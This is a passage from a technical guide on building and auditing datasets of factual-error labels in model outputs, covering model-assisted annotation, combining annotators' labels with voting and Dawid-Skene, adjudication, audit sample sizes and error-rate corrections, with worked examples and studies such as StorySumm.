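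The last step makes it harder for a model's mistake to get through than for a person's, because two people have to accept it. As in the earlier calculation with two verifiers, this also rejects some real errors.

Showing suggestions only after people have marked errors themselves loses most of the time saving, because people still do the whole task first. But it lets the project measure the model's contribution. The original marks show how many errors people found alone, and the changes show how many more they found with the suggestions and how often a suggestion led someone to delete a correct mark. A project that can't do this for every output could do it for a random tenth and show suggestions from the start on the rest.

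The annotation software should record whether each mark came from a person, a model or both, so that researchers can leave out the model's contributions when testing similar models. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) is a free annotation platform that supports pre-filled marks and attention checks and keeps earlier annotations when someone revises them, so projects don't need to build all of this themselves.

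### Using a model alone

Using a model alone is far cheaper than paying people. Kasner and colleagues estimated in 2025 that crowd workers cost $500 per 1,000 outputs, compared with $10.50 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $3.60 for o3-mini. The two models took 9 and 22 seconds per output, while the workers took about two minutes. Giving workers a model's suggestions would therefore cost almost nothing extra, but the workers would still cost nearly as much as before. If the suggestions saved 2% to 12% of the workers' time, as in Riley and colleagues' study, the total would fall only from $500 to between $440 and $490.

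The models' marks were similar in quality to those of crowd workers. Researchers who did not know which model had made each mark judged 49.5% of the models' marks fully correct, compared with the 45% reported earlier for crowd workers. The comparison is rough because the sample of models' marks also covered propaganda techniques, a harder task, while the human sample covered only the texts about weather, phones and football. The models that reasoned step by step before answering did better, with 56.4% correct.

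The models' mistakes included marking rounded numbers as misleading and reporting that wind-speed data was missing when it was there. Clearer rules might prevent the first kind, but the second resembles a crowd worker's failed search. The models' correct marks overlapped with the crowd's by only 24% of characters when the categories had to match and 51% when they did not. The models and the crowd probably each found errors that the other missed, which supports Kasner and colleagues' suggestion that models mark the text first and people edit the marks.

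A model and a person may also miss the same errors. On the FINAL benchmark, the best of four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.67. The errors the models missed were most often true facts that were absent from the source. Peisakhovsky and colleagues replaced such facts with false ones, for example by changing a correct city to another in the same country, and GPT-4o then caught 88% of the replacements. It had apparently missed the originals because they matched what it had learned in training, and a reviewer who knows the same facts may miss them too.

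The models also raised many false alarms. Sometimes they missed an obvious inference from the source, and sometimes they reported omissions, although the prompt told them to check only what the summary said. Reviewers can reject reported omissions quickly, because they only need to see that the report isn't about a statement in the summary.

Studies from 2026 do not yet show that a model alone can replace careful annotators. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, the automatic methods, including seven language models, agreed with a human annotator substantially less than two people agreed with each other. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* found that models had particular trouble with rare kinds of error. Human marking was also inconsistent, with an overlap between rounds of at most 0.51 F1.

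Other results are more favourable but harder to interpret. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated a sample of error marks in mathematics, science and programming answers at about 4.6 out of 5, but they had help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the ratings are not an independent human check. The strongest *DeepFact* agent, which used GPT-5, matched 87% of the final labels, but its arguments had helped shape those labels.

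A human reviewer is more useful when a model marks too much than when it marks too little. *LEMON* used a model alone to label errors under RAGTruth's rules. In a manual check, the model mostly marked too much and rarely missed a clear error. A person could remove many of those false marks without searching for new errors. If a model marks too little, a reviewer who only checks the model's marks has almost nothing to correct.

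A model's performance on one dataset doesn't reliably predict its performance on another. On Kasner and colleagues' texts, o3-mini agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but it marked almost nothing in the hotel highlights. Kasner and colleagues recommend comparing a model's marks with expert marks on a sample of the new data before relying on the model.

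## Combining several annotators' labels

When several people annotate the same output, their marks rarely match, so researchers have to combine them into one set of labels. They can drop unreliable annotators, take a majority vote, give some annotators more weight than others, or ask an adjudicator to settle disputes.

### Turning spans into votes

*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) uses a simple voting baseline for spans that splits the text into words and counts how many annotators marked each one.

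Suppose three annotators notice the error in the museum summary's sentence "It opens every day." One highlights "opens every day", another "every day" and the third only "day". The correct span is "every day".

| Rule | Words kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union (anyone marked the word) | "opens every day" | 67% | 100% |
| Majority (at least two marked it) | "every day" | 100% | 100% |
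| Intersection (everyone marked it) | "day" | 100% | 50% |

The union of the annotators' labels keeps every real error that anyone found, along with everyone's false marks, so it favours recall over precision. The intersection favours precision over recall because it keeps only what every annotator marked.

Voting word by word can also leave broken spans. *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2018) combined crowd workers' marks on names in news articles. Each word had a label showing whether it began a name, continued one or was outside any name. Majority voting produced 81 names that had a continuation label but no beginning label.

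Voting on whole sentences avoids this problem. All three annotators marked something in "It opens every day", so the vote is unanimous. But this method counts two annotators as agreeing even when they mark different parts of a sentence for different reasons.

### Dropping annotators

The simplest approach is to discard all labels from annotators who failed the attention checks. This only works if each output has enough annotators that some labels remain, and the hotel study had too few.

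Researchers can also drop people who often disagree with the others. For *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) had eight Mechanical Turk workers label each of several thousand Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. In the first two large batches, only 75% and 71% of labels matched the majority. A few prolific workers were labelling at random or always choosing the same answer, although all had approval rates of at least 98%. The researchers flagged anyone who matched the majority of the other workers less than 25% of the time. After they had the flagged work redone, agreement in the two batches rose to 87% and 91%.

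They then discarded posts on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed, which raised agreement across the dataset from 74% to 80%. This second rise was bound to happen because they had removed the posts with the least agreement, so it doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

Filtering by agreement works less well when errors are rare. If 5% of statements are wrong, an annotator who marks nothing matches a correct majority 95% of the time. A careful annotator who finds errors that the others miss will match the majority less often and may look worse. Simpson and Gurevych similarly note that scoring annotators by overall accuracy rewards anyone who always picks the most common label. A project should estimate each person's recall and false-alarm rate separately, using hidden outputs with known answers.

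### Majority votes

Majority voting removes false marks that only one person makes, but it also removes real errors that only one person finds. If three annotators make mistakes independently and each has recall *r*, the recall of their majority vote is:

*r*² × (3 − 2*r*)

If each annotator finds 70% of the errors, the vote finds 78%. At 50%, voting makes no difference. At 30%, the vote finds only 22%, fewer than a single annotator would.

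Simpson and Gurevych's results show this loss in real data. With about five workers per article, majority voting had a precision of 80% but a recall of only 55%, and its F1 of 0.65 was lower than the best single worker's 0.67. The workers were finding names, which doesn't require checking a source, so the figures for factual errors could be quite different.

A majority vote also gives every annotator's label equal weight. In an invented example, three new annotators check 1,000 statements, 20% of which are wrong. A and B each have a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. C has a recall of 95% but a false-alarm rate of 80%, because C marks most statements as wrong.

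Suppose A and C mark a statement and B does not. The majority vote labels it an error. To find the probability that it really is one, multiply the share of errors by the chance that each annotator would respond this way to an error, and do the same for correct statements:

- error: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0171
- correct: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0576
- probability of an error: 0.0171 ÷ (0.0171 + 0.0576) = 23%

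A's mark and B's decision not to mark cancel out, leaving only C's mark, which is weak evidence because C marks correct statements nearly as often as errors. C's decision not to mark a statement is stronger evidence, because C leaves 20% of correct statements unmarked but only 5% of errors.

The table compares several rules for the same 1,000 statements, of which 200 are errors.

| Rule | Real errors marked | Correct statements marked | Precision | Recall |
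|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 180 | 80 | 69% | 90% |
| Union of all three | 200 | 670 | 23% | almost 100% |
| Majority of three | 196 | 123 | 61% | 98% |
| Intersection of all three | 154 | 6 | 96% | 77% |
| Mark if an error is more likely than not | 162 | 8 | 95% | 81% |

The majority vote gets 127 statements wrong, more than A's 100. The last rule gets only 46 wrong. In this example, it marks a statement only when both A and B do, regardless of C's label.

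### Estimating reliability with Dawid-Skene

The calculation above requires each annotator's recall and false-alarm rate. Researchers can measure these on items with known answers. If they have no such items, they can estimate the rates from the annotations themselves with a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. The method assumes that each annotator's rates are fixed and that annotators make mistakes independently of one another.

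*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the method for any number of labels. With only two, "error" and "correct", the steps are:

1. Give each statement a starting probability *p* of being an error, such as the share of annotators who marked it.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were right, and estimate the rates from them. The overall share of errors is the average *p*. An annotator's recall is the sum of *p* over the statements they marked, divided by the sum of *p* over all the statements they judged. The false-alarm rate is the same calculation with 1 − *p* in place of *p*.
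3. Use the new rates to recalculate *p* for every statement, as in the example with A, B and C.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Annotators who usually agree with the emerging answers gain influence, which changes the answers, which in turn changes the estimates of everyone's reliability.

Dawid-Skene estimates each annotator's recall and false-alarm rate separately, which is its main advantage over giving each person a single weight. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators who missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms, including two who were wrong more often than right. With three votes per item, majority voting and single weights both recovered 79.4% of the correct labels, and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1%. In a separate simulation without the two bad annotators, its lead was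 only 3 to 3.5 percentage points. The simulated annotators made mistakes independently of each other, so these figures are probably optimistic.

On Simpson and Gurevych's news articles, Dawid-Skene raised recall from 55% to 70% with almost no loss of precision. A closely related version completely missed fewer names than majority voting (829 versus 1,775) but marked more false ones (345 versus 100). Simpson and Gurevych's own method raised recall to 75%. In this method, an annotator's label for one word can also depend on their label for the previous word, so the model can learn that an annotator tends to highlight too much.

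The estimates can be unreliable when there are few annotators. A and B each mark 26% of statements, and both mark 17%. These figures fit the true rates, but they fit almost as well if 35% of statements are wrong and A and B each have 70% recall and a 2.5% false-alarm rate. A statement that only one of them marks has a 20% chance of being an error under the true rates and an 82% chance under the alternative. A third annotator's marks can show which set of rates is right, but C's carry so little information that this would take a lot of data.

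Known answers help solve this problem. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled videos, fixed the labels of a trusted subset and used each annotator's mistakes on that subset as the starting estimates. An error-annotation project could do the same with hidden outputs that experts have marked.

The resulting probabilities also need checking. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, compared stated confidence with accuracy in 39 datasets labelled by people. Majority votes were correct more often than their vote shares implied, while Dawid-Skene labels were correct less often than their stated probabilities. Vote shares understate the majority's accuracy because they reflect how often individual annotators are right. If many independent annotators are each right 80% of the time, about 80% of the votes will be correct, but the majority will be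 right almost every time.

In one of the datasets, ten people judged whether each of 800 statements followed from a short text, a task similar to checking faithfulness. The average gap between confidence and accuracy there was 17 percentage points for majority voting and 7 for Dawid-Skene. Singer and colleagues reduced such gaps by averaging the two methods' probabilities and then rescaling them using items with known answers. Across the 39 datasets, this cut the gap for majority voting from 12.0 to 8.5 points, so the probabilities were still approximate.

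### Mistakes that annotators share

Voting and Dawid-Skene both work best when annotators make different mistakes, but the TRIVIA+ dataset suggests that they often make the same ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* introduced the dataset in May 2026. Its 18 annotators had two rounds of training and feedback before labelling the sentences of 3,224 answers, some of which came with very long sources.

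For the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two did. The researchers then used the Dawid-Skene model to identify and remove several weak annotators, and three of those who were left labelled each item in the rest of the data. An answer counted as unfaithful if the final label of any of its sentences was "contradicted" or "not mentioned".

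At the end of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If mistakes were independent and there were only two possible labels, the figure for pairs would be:

0.77² ÷ (0.77² + 0.23²) = 92%

The task had four labels, so two people who were both wrong would often have chosen different ones. If the wrong labels were equally likely, agreement would have meant 97% accuracy. The lower figure of 89% suggests that annotators made the same mistakes, probably because some sentences were hard for everyone. Adding votes only after a disagreement leaves these shared mistakes unchecked. If the 89% held in the main task, 11% of the labels on which the first two annotators agreed were wrong.

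A typical mistake that annotators share is marking a correct statement as an error because its support is a paraphrase that a keyword search can't find. Suppose 50 of 1,000 correct statements have support of this kind, and each annotator wrongly marks them 80% of the time. Each annotator also marks a random 5% of the other 950.

| Annotators voting | False marks on the 50 paraphrases | False marks on the other 950 | Total | Total if all mistakes were independent |
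|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 48 | 88 | 88 |
| 3 | 45 | 7 | 52 | 22 |
| 5 | 47 | 1 | 48 | 6 |

Voting removes nearly all the random mistakes but increases the shared ones, because the majority is wrong about the paraphrases even more often than a single annotator is. Adding annotators would never bring the total number of mistakes much below 50.

Dawid-Skene can't correct these mistakes either. It would treat five matching marks as strong evidence of an error and lower its estimate of the accuracy of anyone who had found the paraphrase. Simpson and Gurevych acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption when everyone reads the same text, but argue that violating it rarely changes which label is most probable. That may be true on average, but not for statements that most people get wrong.

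### Wrong labels and detector scores

The TRIVIA+ researchers also tested how wrong labels affect the scores of automatic error detectors. They replaced the final labels in several ways, aiming for 15% wrong labels each time, and scored the same detectors against each version. The table gives the F1 of two of the detectors, a language model that judged answers after seeing three examples and a smaller model that the researchers had trained on correct labels.

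| Labels used for the test | Model with three examples | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Disagreeing labels from selected annotators | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Disagreeing labels chosen at random | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Labels flipped at random | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Labels made by a language model | 0.93 | 0.71 |

Randomly flipping labels lowered both scores because the detectors' correct judgments on easy answers were then counted as mistakes. Disagreeing labels from selected annotators hardly changed the scores, possibly because the disagreements were on difficult answers that the detectors often got wrong anyway.

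Labels made by a language model had the opposite effect and raised the first detector's F1 from 0.69 to 0.93. That detector used much the same prompt as the labelling model, so it repeated many of the labelling model's mistakes, which then counted as correct. The labelling model was also only 74.9% accurate, so about 25% of the labels in this version were wrong, rather than 15%. A perfect detector would have been about 75% accurate against these labels. The model with three examples was 93% accurate against them, but 74% accurate against the human labels.

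Wrong labels did less harm in training than in testing. When the researchers trained the smaller model on noisy labels and tested it on the human labels, its F1 fell from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64. A project with a limited budget should therefore spend more on checking its test labels than on checking its training labels.

### Sending disputes to an adjudicator

An adjudicator can recheck the source instead of just counting votes. For *HALAS* (2026), a dataset of invented words in speech transcripts, two professional annotators marked each file and a third settled their disagreements. The two annotators for each language in *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) instead discussed disputed items until they agreed. Discussion costs less than hiring a third annotator, but the more confident annotator may win the argument even when wrong.

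Adjudicating only the disputes can be very efficient. In the earlier example, A and B disagree on 180 of the 1,000 statements. An adjudicator who judged all 180 correctly would raise the number of real errors marked from 162 to 198 and leave the number of false marks at 8. Precision would be 96% and recall 99%.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar way of saving expert time. They scored crowd workers against the majority vote when the workers agreed closely and against an expert's marks when they did not, then gave more work to those with the best scores. With four annotations per sentence, this produced marks about as good as scoring everyone against experts, and it needed 47% less expert work on one dataset and 66% less on another. However, most workers had annotated only a small part of the data, so the researchers generated the missing annotations by distorting expert marks. Annotations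 made this way probably understate how often a whole crowd makes the same mistake.

Settling annotators' disagreements is not enough when they miss most errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied chatbot answers to medical questions, mainly about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers checked the answers section by section. They disagreed on 402 of the 1,741 sections that contained claims and had at least two annotators, and agreed that there was an error in only six.

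Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors, and it flagged 389 sections that no annotator had marked. These and a few others brought the total for adjudication to 834 sections. Medical experts judged that about 84% of them contained an error, and a separate group of fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence, judged that about 75% did.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| First annotators, against medical experts | 87% | 21% |
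| First annotators, against fact-checkers | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-5, against medical experts | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-5, against fact-checkers | 90% | 80% |

If three independent annotators each had a recall of 20%, a majority vote would find only 10% of the errors, and the union of their marks would find 49%. When recall is this low, sending every mark to an adjudicator makes more sense than voting. If Cecil and Freedman had used only the sections on which the first annotators agreed, GPT-5's precision would have appeared to be 2%, because nearly all the errors it found would have counted as false alarms.

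The 20% may underestimate how many errors the annotators could have been expected to find. Adjudicators accepted some problems that the original instructions did not cover, such as missing information and bad citations. They also read the annotators' and GPT-5's comments before making a final decision, so a persuasive but wrong comment could have influenced them. But errors that neither the annotators nor GPT-5 noticed never reached an adjudicator, so every recall figure in the table may be too high.

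The adjudicators did not agree well with each other either. Two medical experts judging the same section gave the same answer 81% of the time, but they answered "error" so often that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time, compared with about 62% by chance. Cecil and Freedman therefore treat adjudication as another source of evidence rather than the final truth.

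A similar pattern appeared in MedExpert, an older dataset of medical answers. Medical experts reviewed sections that GPT-5 had flagged but MedExpert's annotators had left unmarked, and judged that 78% of them contained an error. Some of these errors were minor or not clearly medical, so the annotators may have left them unmarked on purpose. Others could have caused harm, such as a wrong claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a prenatal test.

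### Keeping the disagreement

Some disagreements between annotators have no right answer. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6*, a competition for error detectors, had five people judge each output and used the majority label. Its organisers (2024) expected most votes to be nearly unanimous if errors were clear-cut, but many were split. They cautioned that five people are too few to be sure a larger group would also be split.

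The next competition in the series, Mu-SHROOM, preserved disagreement among annotators by giving each span a "soft label", the share of annotators who had marked it, according to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025). To imitate this, the UCSC team ran five systems and counted how many marked each span. Helsinki-NLP's *Welcome to Shroom-visions* announces a further competition, on models that work with images. That competition ranks detectors partly on how well their confidence for each character matches the share of people who marked it.

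Soft labels let users choose a threshold. Someone who wants to catch every error can count any span that at least one annotator marked, while someone who wants few false alarms can require four out of five. But with five annotators, the share who mark a span is an imprecise estimate. If 60% of all annotators would mark it, the share in a random group of five typically differs from that by about 22 percentage points.

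A soft label is the share of annotators who marked a statement, not the probability that the statement contains an error. In the earlier example, two of the three annotators marked the statement, so its soft label was 67%, but the probability of an error was 23%. A split vote can mean that the guidelines are ambiguous or that some annotators missed something. In the museum summary, the disagreement over whether "Entry is free" is misleading or contradictory is worth keeping, but failing to notice the invented café is a mistake.

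A dataset should include each annotator's original marks under an anonymous identifier, the combined label, and any adjudicator's decision with the written reason for it. Users can then apply a different voting rule, re-estimate the annotators' reliability, and see whether a dispute came from an unclear rule or an oversight.

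## Auditing a finished dataset before using it

Combined labels can still be wrong, because neither voting nor adjudication corrects a mistake that nobody disputes. In an audit, experts check a sample of the finished annotations against the sources to estimate how many mistakes remain. Anyone who downloads a dataset can audit it.

### Choosing what to check

An audit needs two random samples: one of marked spans, to estimate precision, and one of unmarked text, to estimate how many errors the annotators missed. The hotel study audited 60 marked spans but no unmarked text.

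Suppose annotators marked 2,000 of the 10,000 statements in a dataset, and experts check 100 statements of each kind.

| Sample | Real errors found | Estimate for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of the 2,000 marked statements | 60 | 1,200 errors marked |
| 100 of the 8,000 unmarked statements | 3 | 240 errors missed |

Precision is 60%, and estimated recall is 1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 240), or 83%. The recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on just three errors found in 100 unmarked statements. The 95% interval for that error rate is 0.6% to 8.5%, which implies between 50 and about 680 missed errors and a recall between 64% and 96%. If the experts checked 400 unmarked statements and found 12 errors, the recall range would narrow to between 74% and 91%. Unmarked text therefore usually needs a larger sample than marked text.

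In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) recommend sampling at least whole sentences rather than separate spans, because spans in the same sentence often depend on each other. They also warn against estimating the error rate from items that an automatic tool has flagged as suspicious. Flagging finds mistakes efficiently, but the flagged items are not typical of the dataset.

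A stratified sample, drawn separately from each error category and from short and long sources, shows where the mistakes are. The overall estimate then has to weight each group by its share of the dataset.

| Category | Share of all marks | Audited precision |
|---|---|---|
| Not checkable | 60% | 40% |
| Misleading | 25% | 50% |
| Contradictory | 15% | 80% |

Weighting each of the three precisions by its share of the marks gives 48.5%, which is the right estimate of the dataset's overall precision. A simple average gives 57%, which is too high.

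Auditors should not know who made a mark, since they may judge a worker more harshly if they know the worker failed the attention checks. Ideally, they also shouldn't know whether anyone marked the statement. The audit form can highlight every sampled statement in the same way and ask whether the source supports it. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), two experts relabelled examples in random order without seeing the earlier labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed an automatic judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards the verdict.

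An audit is more reliable with two auditors than with one. Nahum and colleagues' experts initially agreed on 76% of the examples, which were harder than average, and on 93% after discussing their disagreements. Of the labels they changed, 69% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had found an error that the other had missed. An auditor working alone would tend to reject some correct marks and overlook some errors that the annotators had missed.

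### How many to check

For a large dataset, the number of items needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus *m* is approximately:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

Here *p* is the expected proportion. If it is unknown, 50% is the safe choice because it gives the largest sample. A margin of ten percentage points then requires 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1², or 97 items after rounding up. Small datasets need fewer because the sample covers a larger share of the data.

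| Margin | Items to check in a large dataset | Items to check if there are only 500 | Time for two experts, large dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 81 | 13 hours |
| 5 points | 385 | 218 | 51 hours |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 341 | 142 hours |

The times assume four minutes per item, the average in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), which rechecked labels from 14 fact-checking datasets. The sample sizes apply separately to each figure the audit reports, so an audit that needs a ten-point margin for each of three categories has to check about 290 marks.

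The formula is only a planning aid. Klie and colleagues advise against using the same approximation to calculate the final interval, because it works badly for proportions near zero. If experts find no errors in 30 unmarked statements, the approximate interval is 0% to 0%, while the exact interval is 0% to 11.6%.

Several statements from the same output carry less information than the same number from different outputs, because a hard source can cause several mistakes at once. One solution is to calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled its 82 scientific papers with replacement 10,000 times, recalculating the result each time.

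Teams that only have to decide whether a batch is good enough can use acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. For example, experts check 80 labels and accept the batch if no more than seven are wrong. This rule accepts 95% of batches in which 5% of the labels are wrong, but only 7% of batches in which 15% are wrong. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling can reduce the number of checks by up to half compared with estimating the error rate. But it doesn't provide a precise error rate, so it is better for making decisions during annotation than for describing the finished dataset.

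### Correcting an error rate

An audit can also correct the headline result, the share of outputs that contain an error. Annotators flag some outputs correctly and others by mistake:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

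Suppose annotators flag 42% of outputs, as in the hotel study, and assume their recall is 80% and their false-alarm rate is 30%. The true error rate is then (0.42 − 0.30) ÷ (0.80 − 0.30), or 24%. In a set of 1,000 outputs, 240 would contain errors. Annotators would flag 192 of these and 228 of the 760 correct outputs, 420 in total.

Most recent work on this formula is about language models that grade answers, but the mathematics is the same for human graders. The correction can fail in several ways.

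**The corrected error rate is negative when the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate.** In the hotel study, 76% of workers marked the planted error and 49% marked the clean highlight. With these figures as the recall and false-alarm rate, the observed rate of 42% gives a corrected rate of (0.42 − 0.49) ÷ (0.76 − 0.49), or −26%. The false-alarm rate on one clean text is evidently a poor estimate of how often workers flagged the others. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for a film catalogue were negative because the false-alarm rate was based on only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets negative results to zero, but a zero obtained this way is not evidence that a dataset is free of errors.

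**Recall is close to the false-alarm rate.** Annotators who flag correct outputs almost as often as wrong ones provide little information. The correction divides by the difference between the two rates, so a small difference magnifies every inaccuracy. With a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, an error of two percentage points in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by four points. With a false-alarm rate of 70%, the change is 20 points.

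Uncertainty in the audit also makes the corrected estimate uncertain. If annotators judged 500 outputs, and the audit measured recall on 50 wrong outputs and false alarms on 50 correct ones, the corrected estimate of 24% would have a margin of error of about 22 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because most outputs are correct. Auditing 78 correct outputs and 22 wrong ones instead would reduce the margin to about 19 points without extra work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for choosing this split.

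**The rates come from different data.** Suppose 24% of model A's outputs and 30% of model B's contain errors. Annotators have a recall of 80% for both models, but their false-alarm rate is 30% for A and only 10% for B, because B's outputs have shorter sources. They therefore flag 42% of A's outputs and 31% of B's. Correcting both figures with A's recall and false-alarm rate gives error rates of 24% for A and 2% for B, so B, the worse model, looks even better than it did in the raw figures.

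Fiedler (2026) found this problem in real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. When one language model graded answers to biology questions, the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for those by Qwen 2.5. A comparison that used the same correction for both models confidently favoured the wrong one. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such differences between people's labels too, because mistakes depend on the item's difficulty as well as on the annotator.

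*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a corrected difference between two conditions with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points. It notes that auditing more items would narrow the interval but would not show that the audited items resembled the target data.

A recall measured per span cannot correct an error rate measured per output, because an annotator who misses one span may still flag the output for another. *Catching One in Five* (2026) had a similar mismatch in units and treated its corrected figures as rough illustrations. In one of its batches, an automatic judge flagged nothing although human reviewers confirmed 23 faults, and no correction can recover errors from a set with no flags.

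If experts can audit a random sample of the dataset itself, a simpler method avoids the division:

true rate = experts' rate in the sample + (annotators' rate in the full dataset − annotators' rate in the sample)

If experts find errors in 25% of the sampled outputs, and annotators flagged 44% of the sample and 42% of the full dataset, the estimate is 25 + (42 − 44), or 23%. Fiedler tested a refined version of this method, which weights the difference between the two annotator rates to reduce uncertainty. In simulations, it was more stable than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the grader was poor, but it needs a separate audit for each model compared.

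### StorySumm: high agreement, many missed errors

All these methods treat the experts' judgments as correct. StorySumm, the dataset of story summaries mentioned earlier, shows how much careful annotators and experts can each miss. To build it, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 32 amateur stories from Reddit and had GPT and Claude models write 96 summaries, three per story. The stories averaged only 767 words, so annotators could easily read them in full.

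The researchers first ran the platform comparison described earlier, in which Mechanical Turk workers judged nearly all the summaries faithful. Four people from each platform rated every summary as a whole, and a summary counted as faithful if at least three of the four judged it faithful. The researchers continued with Upwork and advised others not to use Mechanical Turk for this work.

Three Upwork freelancers who had passed a short test then labelled every sentence and explained each error they found. Each earned $100 for the full set. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence. Their agreement was very high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.85), and they judged 63.5% of the summaries faithful.

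Subbiah and colleagues tried two further protocols. In one, three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole, without seeing the other labels, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. Before discussion, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries. In the other, GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary, and its prompt required it to suggest an error even if there was none. Three new Upwork workers then accepted or rejected each suggestion before judging the summary.

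The final labels combined all three protocols. The researchers accepted every error that the sentence annotators or the experts found, but checked the errors from the model-assisted protocol by hand and removed the ones they considered wrong.

| Protocol | Summaries judged unfaithful | Share judged faithful | Found of the final 60 unfaithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels | 35 | 63.5% | 35 |
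| Experts | 43 | 55% | 43 |
| Model-assisted | 65 | 32% | 50 |
| Combined | 60 | 37.5% | 60 |

The sentence annotators missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, despite their high agreement. The experts missed 17, including 11 that the sentence annotators had caught. The model-assisted protocol found the most, but the review overturned 15 of its 65 unfaithful labels (23%).

Most of the errors people missed involved small details. In one story, a man turns down a goddess and his husband then insults her, but the summary attributes both acts to the same man. Only the model-assisted protocol caught this. Only the experts noticed that another summary gives a stray dog's real name as Tomorrow, when the dog just believes that is its name because a girl once told it "I'll see you tomorrow".

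An auditor can also use the overlap between two protocols to roughly estimate how many errors both missed. The sentence annotators found 35 unfaithful summaries and the experts found 43, with 24 in common. If the two groups missed errors independently, the total would be about 35 × 43 ÷ 24, or 63, close to the final 60. But subtle errors are probably hard for everyone, which would make the real total higher. False marks could also distort the estimate.

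Combining all the errors found by two protocols assumes that neither over-marks. The researchers labeled 11 summaries unfaithful only because the sentence annotators had, although the experts had judged them faithful. If all 11 were false alarms, the share of faithful summaries would be 49% instead of 37.5%. It is unlikely that all 11 were, since the model-assisted workers also judged nine of them unfaithful, though not necessarily for the same reason. Assuming no over-marking may be reasonable for annotators who explain every error and agree closely, but not for the hotel study's two groups.

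### Detector scores on the new labels

Subbiah and colleagues scored automatic error detectors against both sets of labels. The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Method | Original sentence labels | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| FABLES, which has GPT-4 check each claim | 67.1% | 65.3% |
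| GPT-4, asked about the whole summary | 63.0% | 57.8% |
| Claude 3, asked about the whole summary | 57.1% | 54.2% |
| MiniCheck, a small trained model | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AlignScore, on 63 test summaries | 49.9% | 54.6% |
| UniEval, on 63 test summaries | 45.4% | 54.3% |
| Experts | 68.7% | 85.8% |

FABLES's balanced accuracy barely changed, but its "faithful" ratings became much less reliable. Of the 51 summaries it classed as faithful, 11 were unfaithful according to the original labels and 25 according to the combined ones. UniEval improved the most, partly because the researchers used the new labels to reset its threshold for classing a summary as faithful.

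FABLES scored almost as well as the experts on the original labels, but 20 points below them on the combined labels. That gap exaggerates the difference because the combined labels count everything the experts found as a real error, so the experts could not have any false alarms. A fair comparison would need labels from people who had no part in either protocol.

### Re-audits of other datasets

Researchers have since rechecked several older datasets, usually by looking for labels that differ from language models' answers. Nahum and colleagues sampled 160 examples from each of four datasets in TRUE, a widely used collection for testing factual-error detectors. One of them, MNBM, contains the BBC news summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated. Four language models labelled each example, and experts rechecked those where the models' combined answer differed from the original label.

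| Dataset | Models disputed the label | Experts overturned the label | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM, news summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN, dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC, fact-checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
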